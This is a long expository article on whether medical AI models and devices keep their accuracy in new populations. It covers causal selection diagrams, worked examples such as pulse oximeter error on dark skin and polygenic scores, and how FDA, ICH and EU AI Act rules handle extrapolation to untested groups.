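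A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the pneumonia software. In the hospital data, 80% of adult cases are severe, so severity has a standard deviation of 40 points. In the clinics, 40% are severe, one standard deviation lower. After accounting for severity, the remaining variation in whether the software catches a case has a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the unmeasured differences were as large as the measured one, the 77% estimate could be off by up to 29 points, so the true figure could be as low as 48%.

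This answer is discouraging but sensible, since two populations that differ so much in severity probably differ in other ways too. It is also uncertain, because Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when the recruitment method changes, as it does here. Clinic patients become hospital patients when a family doctor decides they are ill enough.

### Do models built on causes travel better?

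Many computer scientists have hoped to make models work in untested populations by choosing inputs that cause the outcome. If smoking causes a disease everywhere, a model that uses smoking should work everywhere, while one that uses a local correlate of the disease may fail elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

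Each dataset was divided into domains. In the diabetes task the domains were racial groups, so the test resembles a regulator's problem with an absent group. Nastl and Hardt trained models in some domains, tested them in others, and compared models that used different sets of inputs. They sorted the inputs by their causal relation to the outcome, consulting published research and, for two intensive-care tasks, a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. They put obesity and diet in a wider set of "arguably causal" inputs, because people with diabetes may change how they eat. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely.

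In all 16 tasks, allowing for sampling error, models that used every available input were the most accurate in both the original and the new domains. Models that used the wider set of arguable causes came second, and those that used only the strict set of causes came last. In the diabetes task, accuracy was about 87% in the original domain and about 83% in the new one, with only small differences between the sets of inputs. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had any. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguable causes.

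The comparison counts less against the causes-only models than it appears to, because in 7 of the 16 tasks they essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The datasets contained too few strong causes. For predicting a patient's length of stay in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt could identify only 5 clear causes among 7,491 inputs. Predicting the same outcome for everyone can also make a model look stable. For deaths in hospital, the causes-only model lost less accuracy than the full model when applied to a new population, but only because it predicted that everyone would survive.

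In one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, models did better in new domains without the input that recorded which skill the question tested. This went against the general result, but it doesn't support relying on causal inputs, because the skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study. Nastl and Hardt could not explain why removing it helped.

Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory, which guarantees that a model using all the direct causes and no other variables has the smallest worst-case error when the other variables may change by any amount and the way the causes produce the outcome stays fixed. Real datasets seldom include all the causes, and real populations seldom differ by that much. In their simulations, the populations had to differ strongly before the causes-only model performed better. If two populations contain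 the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other, and leaving out information can only make predictions worse.

A developer who tells a regulator that a model will work abroad because it uses only causes has no support from these 16 tasks. The results are much weaker evidence about selection diagrams, which don't imply that a model should use only causes. In the artificial example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, the diagram favoured a symptom over the causes because the symptom arose in the same way everywhere. A proper test would involve drawing a diagram for each task, using it to predict each model's accuracy in the new domain, and comparing the prediction with the result, which Nastl and Hardt didn't set out to do.

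Nastl and Hardt also name two medical problems in which causal knowledge may help, and the better known is predicting deaths from pneumonia. In the American hospital data that researchers used in the 1990s, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there saved them. A model that learned this association would predict well for new patients in the same hospitals, but using its predictions to decide whom to send home would be dangerous. Anyone who drew "asthma → intensive care → survival" would have seen that the association depends on the hospital's rules.

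### A benchmark where some scores held and others halved

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, had AI agents build medical prediction models and then tested some of the models on patients from another place or period. They also built simple standard models as a baseline, which separates the difficulty of predicting for new patients from the skill of the agents. Scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, and the table shows the share of its score that each kind of model kept on the new patients. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running on a small language model from Alibaba.

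| Outcome and move | Simple baseline | Models built by Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence or death, Dutch registry to a separate trial | 100% | 99% |
| Breast cancer death, earlier to later years of an American registry | 99% | 103% |
| Death in intensive care, to new American hospitals | 99% | 100% |
| Sepsis, to a new hospital | 52% | 52% |
| Sepsis, with 500 labelled patients from the new hospital | 65% | 67% |

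Three of the moves did almost no harm, but the sepsis models lost about half their score when moved to a new hospital. More sophisticated modelling didn't help much. Across all four agents, the share of the score retained after the sepsis move ranged from 41% to 63%. Adding 500 patients from the new hospital to the roughly 20,000 from the first recovered a little under a third of the loss.

Differences in when hospitals order tests and treatment for sepsis might explain the pattern, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it was devised after the scores were known. Death is the same event in every hospital, but sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has no single decisive test. The dataset marks its onset partly by when doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. If one hospital orders them earlier or more often, the diagram needs a selection node on the label itself,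 and a model that has learned one hospital's habits will raise alarms at the wrong time in another. An analyst drawing the diagram for deaths in intensive care would probably have added selection nodes too, since hospitals differ in whom they admit and how they treat patients. The analyst would then have expected a failure that didn't happen.

There are also more mundane explanations. The sepsis score rewards timely alarms, so it depends on a cut-off, which can go wrong in a new hospital even if the model still ranks patients well. The intensive-care score is an AUC, which needs no cut-off. The intensive-care models were trained on data from many hospitals, and the sepsis models on data from one hospital system. Both versions of the intensive-care task use the same test patients, but the ordinary sepsis task has its own, drawn from both hospital systems, so some of the drop may be because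 the second hospital's patients are harder to predict.

Results were more consistent for age. In all four tasks on predicting deaths in intensive care, models performed worst on the oldest third of patients in every valid run, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.084 below that for the best age group. The simple baselines had nearly the same gap, which suggests that it comes more from the patients than from the modelling. The agents checked their models' performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 runs.

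### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but fell to 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

The reason was the mixture of hospitals in the training data. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which institution an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. A diagram of the training data has the path "pneumonia ← hospital → image", which carries information that is useless in Indiana. The developers could have drawn this diagram before training, because they already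 knew how common pneumonia was in each dataset and that the hospitals used different machines. But nobody could have shown in the diagram how easily a network would pick up the hospital's traces from the image.

In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that medical imaging models use signs of a patient's age, sex and race as shortcuts in diagnosis. The researchers could correct the resulting gaps between groups in the original data, but the corrected models were often not the fairest ones on data from new hospitals. A regulator therefore can't assume that scores that are equal across groups in the source population will be equal in a new one.

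### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red and more infrared light than blood that doesn't, so the relative absorption of the two indicates how much oxygen the blood holds. Skin, bone and pigment absorb a steady amount of light, while the amount absorbed by arterial blood varies with each heartbeat. The device divides the varying part of each signal by the steady part, which should cancel everything except the effect of the arterial blood. It then converts the result to an oxygen saturation using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to data from healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take blood samples.

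The cancellation that should make skin colour irrelevant is imperfect. Andrew Bierman and colleagues argued in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2024 that the error arises because the red light covers a band of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that gets through dark skin is on average a slightly deeper red. Blood low in oxygen absorbs less of that deeper red, and because the device calculates a higher oxygen level from weaker absorption, its reading is too high.

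The volunteer studies were poorly suited to revealing this. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended at least 10 healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. For an ordinary fingertip sensor, the typical error (the root mean square of the differences from the blood samples) should be no more than 3 points across all participants combined. Suppose the errors for eight volunteers scatter by 2 points around zero, and the errors for the two with dark skin scatter by 2 points around an overestimate of 3.5 points. The typical error is 4.0 points for those two but 2.5 for all ten, so the device passes.

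In a December 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared reassuring pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96% with blood samples taken from the same patients within minutes. At the University of Michigan, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second dataset, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors relying on the oximeter would have missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients.

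Pulse oximeters' error on dark skin was foreseeable by 2005. Engineers in the 1980s who drew a causal diagram from skin pigment to light at the sensor to the oximeter's reading would have had a good reason to delete the last arrow, because the division in the oximeter's calculation was supposed to remove the effect of pigment. But a 2005 laboratory study by Philip Bickler and colleagues, cited in FDA's 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, compared 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When true saturation was between 60% and 70%, three common oximeters read on average 3.6 points too high in the first group and 0.4 points too high in the second. A diagram drawn after 2005 without an arrow from pigment to reading would have contradicted published data.

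Even with the arrow, nobody could have known how much harm to expect. Bickler's volunteers were healthy, and the largest errors came at saturations far below those at which doctors usually make decisions. Hospital patients are ill and often have poor circulation, and a panel that advised the FDA in 2022 thought such factors explained some of the difference between groups. The hospital data also record patients' race, not their skin tone. The diagram can't replace testing, but it is a good reason to test more people with dark skin, in hospital as well as in the laboratory.

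The FDA draft, issued in January 2025, asks for much more than the old guidance:

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Darkest skin tones | 2 people or 15% | at least 25% |
| Pairs of readings and blood samples | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Accuracy | typical error over everybody | typical error over everybody, and limits on the difference between skin tones |

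The draft divides volunteers into three groups on a ten-step scale of skin tone, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each group. The average error must differ between any two groups by less than 3.5 points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above that. A manufacturer has to show with statistical confidence that its device meets both limits. The device in the invented example, which passed the old test, would fail this one. Manufacturers should also measure the colour of the skin where the sensor sits, so that the test covers the mechanism, as the diagram implies it should, and not only a label such as race.

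For children under 12, the FDA's draft recommends testing the children's sensor on adults of all skin tones, then checking it against blood samples from children in the intended age range. Testing adults alone may not be enough, because the sensors fit small fingers and feet differently, and the volunteer studies enrol only healthy adults who can tolerate low oxygen. The FDA acknowledges that the children's samples may not cover the full range of saturations. The plan works if pigment affects the reading in a baby as it does in an adult, which is plausible given the optics. Where children's skin at the sensor is likely to vary more in colour than the adults' did, the draft suggests assessing the children's skin tone too.

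The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* web page still described the document as a draft in June 2026, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The error also affects other measurements. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (November 2026) reported a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Sleep clinics often count an interruption of breathing only if the patient's oxygen reading also falls. Among interruptions that airflow sensors detected, this rule counted roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones. Any model that takes such counts as an input will carry the same error, and a diagram for that model needs a selection node on the oxygen reading even if the disease is identical in both groups.

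### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects in large studies whose participants are mostly of European ancestry, and the scores predict less accurately for everyone else. In 2022 Florian Privé and colleagues built scores for 245 traits from British participants in UK Biobank and tested them on other participants in the same cohort, so that the measurements were similar. On average, the scores explained about 65% as much of the variation among people of Indian ancestry as among the British, 49% as much for Chinese ancestry and 18% as much for Nigerian ancestry.

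Geneticists can say in advance why this should happen. The studies test markers spread along the genome, and a marker usually predicts the trait only because it tends to be inherited together with a nearby variant that affects it. How closely the two go together depends on a population's history. Consider a single causal variant. The share of variation in the trait that its marker explains is:

R² = r² × 2p(1 − p) × b² ÷ V

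Suppose the effect of one copy of a causal variant (b) and the total variation in the trait (V) are the same in two populations. The squared correlation between the marker and the variant (r²) is 0.8 in the source population and 0.4 in the target, and the variant's frequency (p) is 30% in the source and 10% in the target. The weaker correlation halves the marker's accuracy. The rarer variant cuts it by a further 57%, because accuracy is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 in the source and 0.09 in the target. Together, these differences leave the marker with 21% of its original accuracy, even though the variant has the same effect.

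In *Nature Communications* in 2020, Ying Wang, Loïc Yengo and colleagues published a formula for how accurately a genetic score built from many variants in one population predicts a trait in another. It allows the correlations between variants, their frequencies, their effects and the heritability of the trait to differ between populations. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, they found that differences in correlation and frequency alone explained 70% to 80% of the accuracy that European scores lose in people of African ancestry.

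This is transport in the strict sense. The frequencies and correlations come from the target population's DNA, without any health records, and the causal effects come from the source population and are assumed to be the same in both. A selection diagram would have nodes on how common the variants are and on how they are linked to the markers, but none on the effects. Sile Hu, Simon Myers and colleagues tested the assumption of shared effects in *Nature Genetics* in 2025. People of mixed ancestry carry some stretches of DNA from European ancestors and some from African ones. In the European stretches, the markers should track the causal variants as well as they did in the original studies, so if a score still predicts badly there, the effects must differ. For 47 of 53 traits in UK Biobank, the effects were nearly the same, with an estimated correlation of 0.98. However, everybody in the test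 lived in Britain, so it is weak evidence about people whose diet and surroundings are different.

Geneticists could have predicted the direction of the failure, because they had known for years that markers stand in for causal variants and that the links between the two vary between populations. The formula for the expected loss came only after the losses were well known, but its inputs were available without testing a score on anyone in the target population, so a developer could now use it before applying for approval.

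The calculation would still overestimate accuracy in a new population. If a score keeps only 20% of its accuracy there and the formula accounts for three-quarters of the loss, the formula predicts a loss of 60 percentage points instead of 80, so it forecasts that the score will keep 40%, twice the true figure.

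## What do regulators ask for now?

The FDA recommends that developers of AI devices test on data that represent the intended-use population, explain any gaps and report results for subgroups. It doesn't ask them to calculate how much accuracy a device will lose in a new population, as geneticists can roughly do for polygenic scores.

Most of this advice is in the January 2025 draft guidance that contains the invented electrocardiogram software. The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, for documents it would publish if resources allowed, and the year ended without one. According to Taylor, the AI guidance has since moved up to the first tier, and the pulse oximeter guidance is in the second. Even the final version won't be binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a developer may take another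 approach that satisfies the law.

### Test data for the intended population

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks developers to explain how their data represent the intended-use population. The explanation should cover the patients' demographics, their illness (including its severity and subtype), and the sites, equipment and conditions of data collection. A company that followed the draft would at least have to report illness severity and X-ray machines, the two differences that lowered the pneumonia software's estimate for adults at the clinics.

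A reviewer who accepts the explanation infers that the software will perform about as well in use as in the test, because the two groups of patients look alike. Rothwell's warning about tables of patient characteristics applies here, since two groups can match on everything recorded and still differ in something that matters.

The FDA generally considers evaluation at a single hospital inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Three sites give little information about how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose a tenth of American hospitals have old machines on which the software does badly. A random sample of three hospitals would have a 73% chance of including none of them, and it would take 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%. A developer who already suspects that old machines are a problem can include a hospital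 that has them.

The FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment. If a developer claims a certain performance in a subgroup, the study must include enough members of that subgroup to test the claim statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers".

If the electrocardiogram software has a true sensitivity of 84% in Pacific Islanders, the developer would need about 165 Pacific Islanders with Disease X to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats the 75% mark in that group. The specimen study would have about 15. The developer therefore has a reason to claim only that the software works in adults, a claim that covers Pacific Islanders without specific evidence about them. The FDA warns that poor performance in a subgroup may narrow the intended-use population, but 15 cases will seldom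 be enough to show poor performance convincingly.

Old hospital records may not include patients' race or age. In that case the FDA asks the developer to explain why the information is missing, why the test is still informative without it, and how the developer has controlled the resulting risks. A missing subgroup analysis therefore doesn't automatically prevent approval.

The draft is more specific about foreign data, saying that developers who use it for validation should compare the foreign patients with American ones on medical practice, how the disease presents and progresses, how common it is, and demographics. These comparisons are sensible because each difference would affect the results differently. If the disease is more common abroad, a diagnostic model's probabilities will be too high in America. If it presents more severely abroad, the foreign data will probably overstate the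 model's sensitivity in America. The FDA adds that AI devices may need a larger share of American data than other devices because they may be more sensitive to quirks in the data, but it gives no figure.

Under the draft, a developer with data from Munich has to explain how medical practice there compares with practice in the United States. Similar differences exist within the United States, but a developer who has to explain why data from Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles are representative doesn't have to compare practice in those cities with practice in rural Montana.

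Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has put the expectation more strongly. According to MedTech Dive, she said that developers are required to train algorithms on data reflecting the intended-use population and should validate them in that population. Validation matters more for certification, because a model trained only on adults might do well in a proper test on children, and one trained on children might fail it.

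### A worst case for discarded images

In one place, the FDA recommends the kind of worst-case reasoning that produced the bounds for the clinics. Some products reject poor images before they reach the model. The FDA describes two hypothetical products that detect a skin disease from phone photographs using the same model, but one rejects more images than the other. The stricter product will probably score better, because some of the images it rejects are good photographs of difficult cases.

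The FDA suggests recalculating the result as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. If a product rejects 10% of positive cases and catches 90% of the rest, its worst-case sensitivity is 81%.

The same calculation works for people who were never in the test. If we count every child's case at the clinics as missed, the pneumonia software's overall sensitivity is 57.75%, the lower bound calculated earlier. The draft recommends this calculation for images that the software rejects but not for patients whom the developer never enrolled, although the model's performance is unknown in both cases.

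### Comparison with a product already on sale

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI devices authorised by June 2026. Most reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a developer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, and the older device need not use AI.

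The FDA recommends that developers test a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients, so that neither has easier cases. This is a good way to compare the two on those patients, but it doesn't show how they compare on anybody else. Two programs that each catch 77% of adult cases might catch 86% and 55% of cases in children. If the older program's label doesn't mention age, the newer one may also come to market with a label that doesn't mention it, even if nobody has tested either program on children.

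The Congressional Research Service also mentions a proposal to exempt several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification. The FDA would not normally review any test data for those devices before sale.

### Plans for later changes

A developer who lacks data on a group may hope to collect them after approval. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a developer can get permission in advance for later changes to an AI device. The original application must include a plan that describes each change, the method for developing and testing it, the criteria the new version must meet, and the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

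The FDA says a plan may cover use in a specific subpopulation within the originally indicated population, after the developer has retrained the model on a larger dataset for that group. A plan must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, its original indications.

For the pneumonia company, this helps more with a scarce group than an absent one. If its label covers all adults but its data include few patients over 80, it can plan to collect more data from that group, retrain the software and release the new version if it meets the criteria. If its label covers only adults, a plan generally can't add children, because that would widen the indications. The plan could include children only if the original label already covered them, which would require the agency to approve the software for children before the data arrived.

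*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the agency's examples of which changes a developer's plan can cover. The developer of a skin-lesion tool could use a plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add thermal imaging or offer the tool directly to patients. Adding smartphones still extrapolates to untested equipment, but the specification and a test the developer must run make this safer.

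The most useful feature of a plan is that the developer commits to the acceptance criteria before seeing the results. A developer who misses the criteria or changes the method will probably need a new application. The plan can also allow different versions at different sites if the developer describes the local conditions that justify them. When a version is adapted to a single clinic, its target population is that clinic's patients. This makes representative data much easier to define, though the clinic may have too few cases for a precise test.

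The FDA also recommends that developers monitor performance after approval, because testing before sale may not control every risk as patients and equipment change. It generally doesn't check a manufacturer's quality system when it reviews a 510(k) submission. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices in use.

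### Rules that already allow extrapolation

Regulators have long accepted conclusions about people who were not in a study, and some of their rules state the assumption more clearly than the AI draft does. For medicines, the main texts come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. E11A (2024) covers children, E5 (1998) covers applying results to a new region, and E17 (2017) covers trials run in several regions at once. For devices, the United States has a law covering children and a regulation, 21 CFR 814.15, covering foreign studies. Under each, the applicant has to support the claim of similarity and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

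| Rule | What must be similar | Possible new evidence if similarity is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| US law on devices for children | Course of the disease and effects of the device | Data from children, alone or combined with adult data |
| ICH E11A | Disease, action of the drug and response to it | Anything from blood levels in children to a full trial |
| ICH E5 | Patients' biology, medical practice and surroundings | A bridging study in the new region |
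| ICH E17 | Relevant characteristics of patients whose regions are pooled | Separate regional results and a search for the cause of any difference |
| 21 CFR 814.15 | Foreign data and American patients and practice | A study in American patients |

A 2007 law on medical devices lets the FDA rely on adult data for a device's effectiveness in children when the disease and the device's effects are "sufficiently similar" in both. It also lets the agency extrapolate from one group of children to another. For devices, "paediatric" means under 22, which probably explains the age limit on the hypothetical electrocardiogram software.

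In 2016 the FDA published guidance on how to apply this law, *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices*. Developers have to consider the quality of the adult data and any differences in the device, the disease and the patients that might change the result. Extrapolation from adults works best when engineers and doctors understand how the device produces its effect. For a diagnostic program, the effect that must be similar in adults and children is how often the program is right, which is what the children's study would have measured. The developer therefore needs other evidence of similarity, but most of the evidence that Laborie and colleagues collected on adult-trained imaging software suggests that its accuracy differs between adults and children.

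Under E11A, a drug company first reviews what is known about how similar the disease, the drug's action and the response are in adults and children, then plans studies to fill the gaps. If the similarities are strong, the company may only need to find a dose that produces the same blood concentration in children as an effective dose does in adults. If they are weak, it may need a full trial in children. In between, the amount of new evidence needed depends on how much uncertainty remains.

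Diagnostic software has no close equivalent to a drug dose. A developer could lower the cut-off for young children until the software flagged enough of their cases, but would need labelled X-rays of children to know where to set the cut-off.

Between full extrapolation and a separate study, a statistician can combine adult and child data. In one method, each adult case counts as a fraction of a child's case. Suppose the pneumonia software catches 770 of 1,000 adult cases and 30 of 50 children's cases. The estimate for children then depends on the fraction:

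(770 × w + 30) ÷ (1,000 × w + 50)

Here w is the weight of an adult case. The estimate for children is 76% if w is 1, 71% if w is 0.1, and 60% if w is 0. The software reaches the 75% mark only if w is at least 0.375. If it performed as well on children as on adults, a result as low as 30 out of 50 would happen less than 1% of the time, so a high weight would be hard to defend. Someone who chose the weight after seeing the results could decide whether the software passes, so the company and the regulator should agree beforehand on the weight and on what to do if the adult and child results conflict.

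### Moving results between regions

E5 divides the differences between regions into intrinsic factors, such as genes, body size and organ function, and extrinsic factors, such as medical practice, diet, smoking and the way researchers run trials. It also lists properties that make a drug more or less sensitive to these differences. For example, a drug is less sensitive if the gap between its effective and harmful doses is wide, and more sensitive if the body clears it through an enzyme that varies between populations.

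Rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reaches about twice the blood concentration in Asian patients as in white patients, and its American label recommends a lower starting dose for them. Regulators can often handle such a difference with a small study of blood levels, without repeating the large trials. When medical practice also differs, or the drug belongs to an unfamiliar class, E5 suggests a controlled clinical trial in the new region.

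E5's division between intrinsic and extrinsic factors would suit diagnostic software, since X-rays may look hazy because patients' lungs differ or because the machines are older. But the FDA's AI draft guidance has no list like E5's of the properties that make a product sensitive to these factors. A developer might use such a list to explain, for example, that a program reading only the shape of an electrocardiogram depends less on local practice than one that uses a doctor's test orders.

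Under E17, a company plans one trial across several regions and decides how many patients to recruit in each. No region has to be large enough to give a conclusive result alone. The company may decide before the trial to pool regions whose patients are alike in characteristics that matter for the disease or the drug, or to pool similar subgroups from different regions. A regulator in a small country can then rely partly on data from patients elsewhere. The same reasoning let the pulse oximeter manufacturer replace nationality with skin tone.

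A trial's results can differ by region. One trial, published in 2009, compared ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older drug in about 18,600 heart patients in 43 countries. Overall, the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes was 16% lower with ticagrelor. Among about 1,400 American patients it was 27% higher, though the confidence interval was wide enough to include a benefit. Analysts examined 37 characteristics and found that only aspirin dose could explain the gap. More than half of the American patients took at least 300 mg of aspirin a day, against about 2% of patients elsewhere.

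The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 with a warning against taking more than 100 mg of aspirin a day with it, because higher aspirin doses seemed to explain the drug's poorer results in US patients. That explanation may be wrong, since a search through 37 characteristics can easily turn up one that fits by chance. If it is right, the difference came from a prescribing habit, and matching trial patients on age, sex and race would not have removed it.

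21 CFR 814.15 allows premarket approval of a medical device based on foreign data alone if the data are applicable to the U.S. population and U.S. medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the FDA can consider the data valid, after an inspection if necessary. The regulation doesn't define "applicable". It covers only premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, and most AI devices use the 510(k) pathway instead.

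A drug regulation has a similar condition. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial took place entirely in China, after its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the company should run further trials first. The agency wanted a multiregional trial that compared the drug with the treatment American patients would normally receive. It also wanted the new trial to measure survival, so the patients' nationality was not its only objection.

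### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, sets requirements for what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, a category that covers most diagnostic software. Unlike the FDA's guidance, these requirements are legally binding.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. They must also record their assumptions about what the data represent, and identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them.

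Under Article 42, a developer who has trained and tested a system on data reflecting the setting where people will use it is presumed to have met the duty concerning that setting. The presumption doesn't extend to the separate duty on representative data or to the system's accuracy.

Suppose the pneumonia company tested its software in German hospitals and wants to sell it to Portuguese clinics. The country and the kind of care both differ, so the company could not rely on the presumption and would have to show in some other way that it had accounted for the differences. Reweighting by severity and machine might be enough for adults, but the Act doesn't specify which methods count. A developer also has some control over the duty because it defines the intended purpose, and "adults in hospital" requires less varied data than "patients with a cough".

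These duties were to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. Amendments in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. In December 2025 it also proposed that the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

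### What the public documents report

In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues published a review in *JAMA Network Open* of the public documents for 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found clinical performance studies reported for 505 of them. Among those 505 reports, 29% included any data by sex and 23% addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested. The share that reported results by race can hardly be higher, because reporting who was in a study is easier than reporting how well the device worked for each group.

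Both teams worked from public summaries, which may leave out subgroup results that the FDA saw. Their counts therefore show what a doctor or hospital can find out before buying a device, not how often the FDA approved one without such results. Both reviews also predate many of the 1,450 devices now authorised, and newer submissions may be better. If the FDA's draft becomes final and developers follow it, labels will describe performance across important subgroups.

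Better reporting would not by itself reveal an absent group, because a table of subgroup results only has rows for groups with cases. A reader would have to notice that children, for example, are missing. The label may not help either, since most of the official statements of use that Zapotoczny and colleagues read don't mention age.

### When a group is absent

The FDA asks about disease severity, height, ethnicity, camera brand and many other characteristics, and doesn't rank them. A reviewer can ask for more data on any of them, and a developer can't tell in advance which gaps will delay approval. Ranking them requires knowing how each characteristic affects the product. Skin tone matters greatly to a pulse oximeter and probably very little to software that reads chest X-rays.

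The draft is also clearer about bad results than about missing ones. If the pneumonia software did badly in children, the FDA might narrow the label to adults. If nobody tested it on children, the draft gives no rule for whether to exclude them, require a study, or accept an argument that they resemble adults. Under the device law, the company would have to make that argument only if it sought an explicit indication for children. A label for "patients with suspected pneumonia" might avoid that requirement.

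The draft recommends that labels describe known limitations. Its example is a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form. A similar note could tell the clinics that the company had tested its software only on adults. The staff would then have to decide what to do with a child's X-ray, with less information than the company had.

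## How could causal diagrams set the evidence a developer must bring?

A regulator could use a selection diagram to work out which gaps in a developer's test data matter and what evidence would fill each one. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) reports that existing standards for clinical algorithms hardly mention transportability, and that most guidelines only ask researchers to comment on generalisability when they discuss their results.

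The review proposed here combines separately published methods, and the combination is untested. The most similar published method is the "Validity Case", which *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes for AI systems that make claims about people. An institution states each claim, gives its evidence and explains the limits, and an assessor decides how far anyone may rely on the claim. The paper doesn't require a diagram, but it sets out what an assessor should do when the evidence falls short.

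### Stating the claim and drawing the diagram

The review starts with a written claim that gives the measure, the threshold, the cut-off, the people and the setting. Sperrin and colleagues' case for targeted validation supports this step. The pneumonia company would need separate claims for adults and for children at the clinics.

The company then draws a causal diagram of how its data came about, following the procedure that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) give in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. The analyst finds out how the hospitals collected and labelled the images, and whether the image influenced the label or the disease influenced both. Next, the analyst lists differences between the development data and the place of use, including different scanners, and checks whether some kinds of patient were more likely to enter the dataset. The paper also includes a general diagram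 of an imaging workflow that analysts can adapt.

To find out whether the image influenced the label, they suggest asking whether digitally editing the image first could have changed the label. Editing it might change a radiologist's reading but not a laboratory result. The answer affects what a sensitivity figure means. Suppose 100 clinic patients have mild pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees only their X-rays recognises it in 75 of them. The software flags 60 of those 75 and 5 of the other 25. Its true sensitivity is 65%, but a study that treated the radiologist's readings as the truth would report 80%.

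The diagram should also include treatment. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a widely used public dataset in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on it may learn to detect the tubes instead of the collapsed lung. A reviewer who saw the path "collapsed lung → tube → image" would ask how well the software performs on X-rays taken before treatment.

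### Marking what may differ

The reviewer should begin with a selection node on every variable and make the company justify removing each one. Pearl and Bareinboim treat a missing node as a claim that the mechanism behind that variable is the same in both populations, so it is reasonable to ask the company to defend that claim. The company can easily justify removing the node on the software's flag.

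A strict reviewer could still block almost every transfer over trivial differences. The company should therefore also be allowed to remove a node by showing that even the largest plausible difference would leave sensitivity above 75%. This is a tipping-point calculation applied to one arrow at a time.

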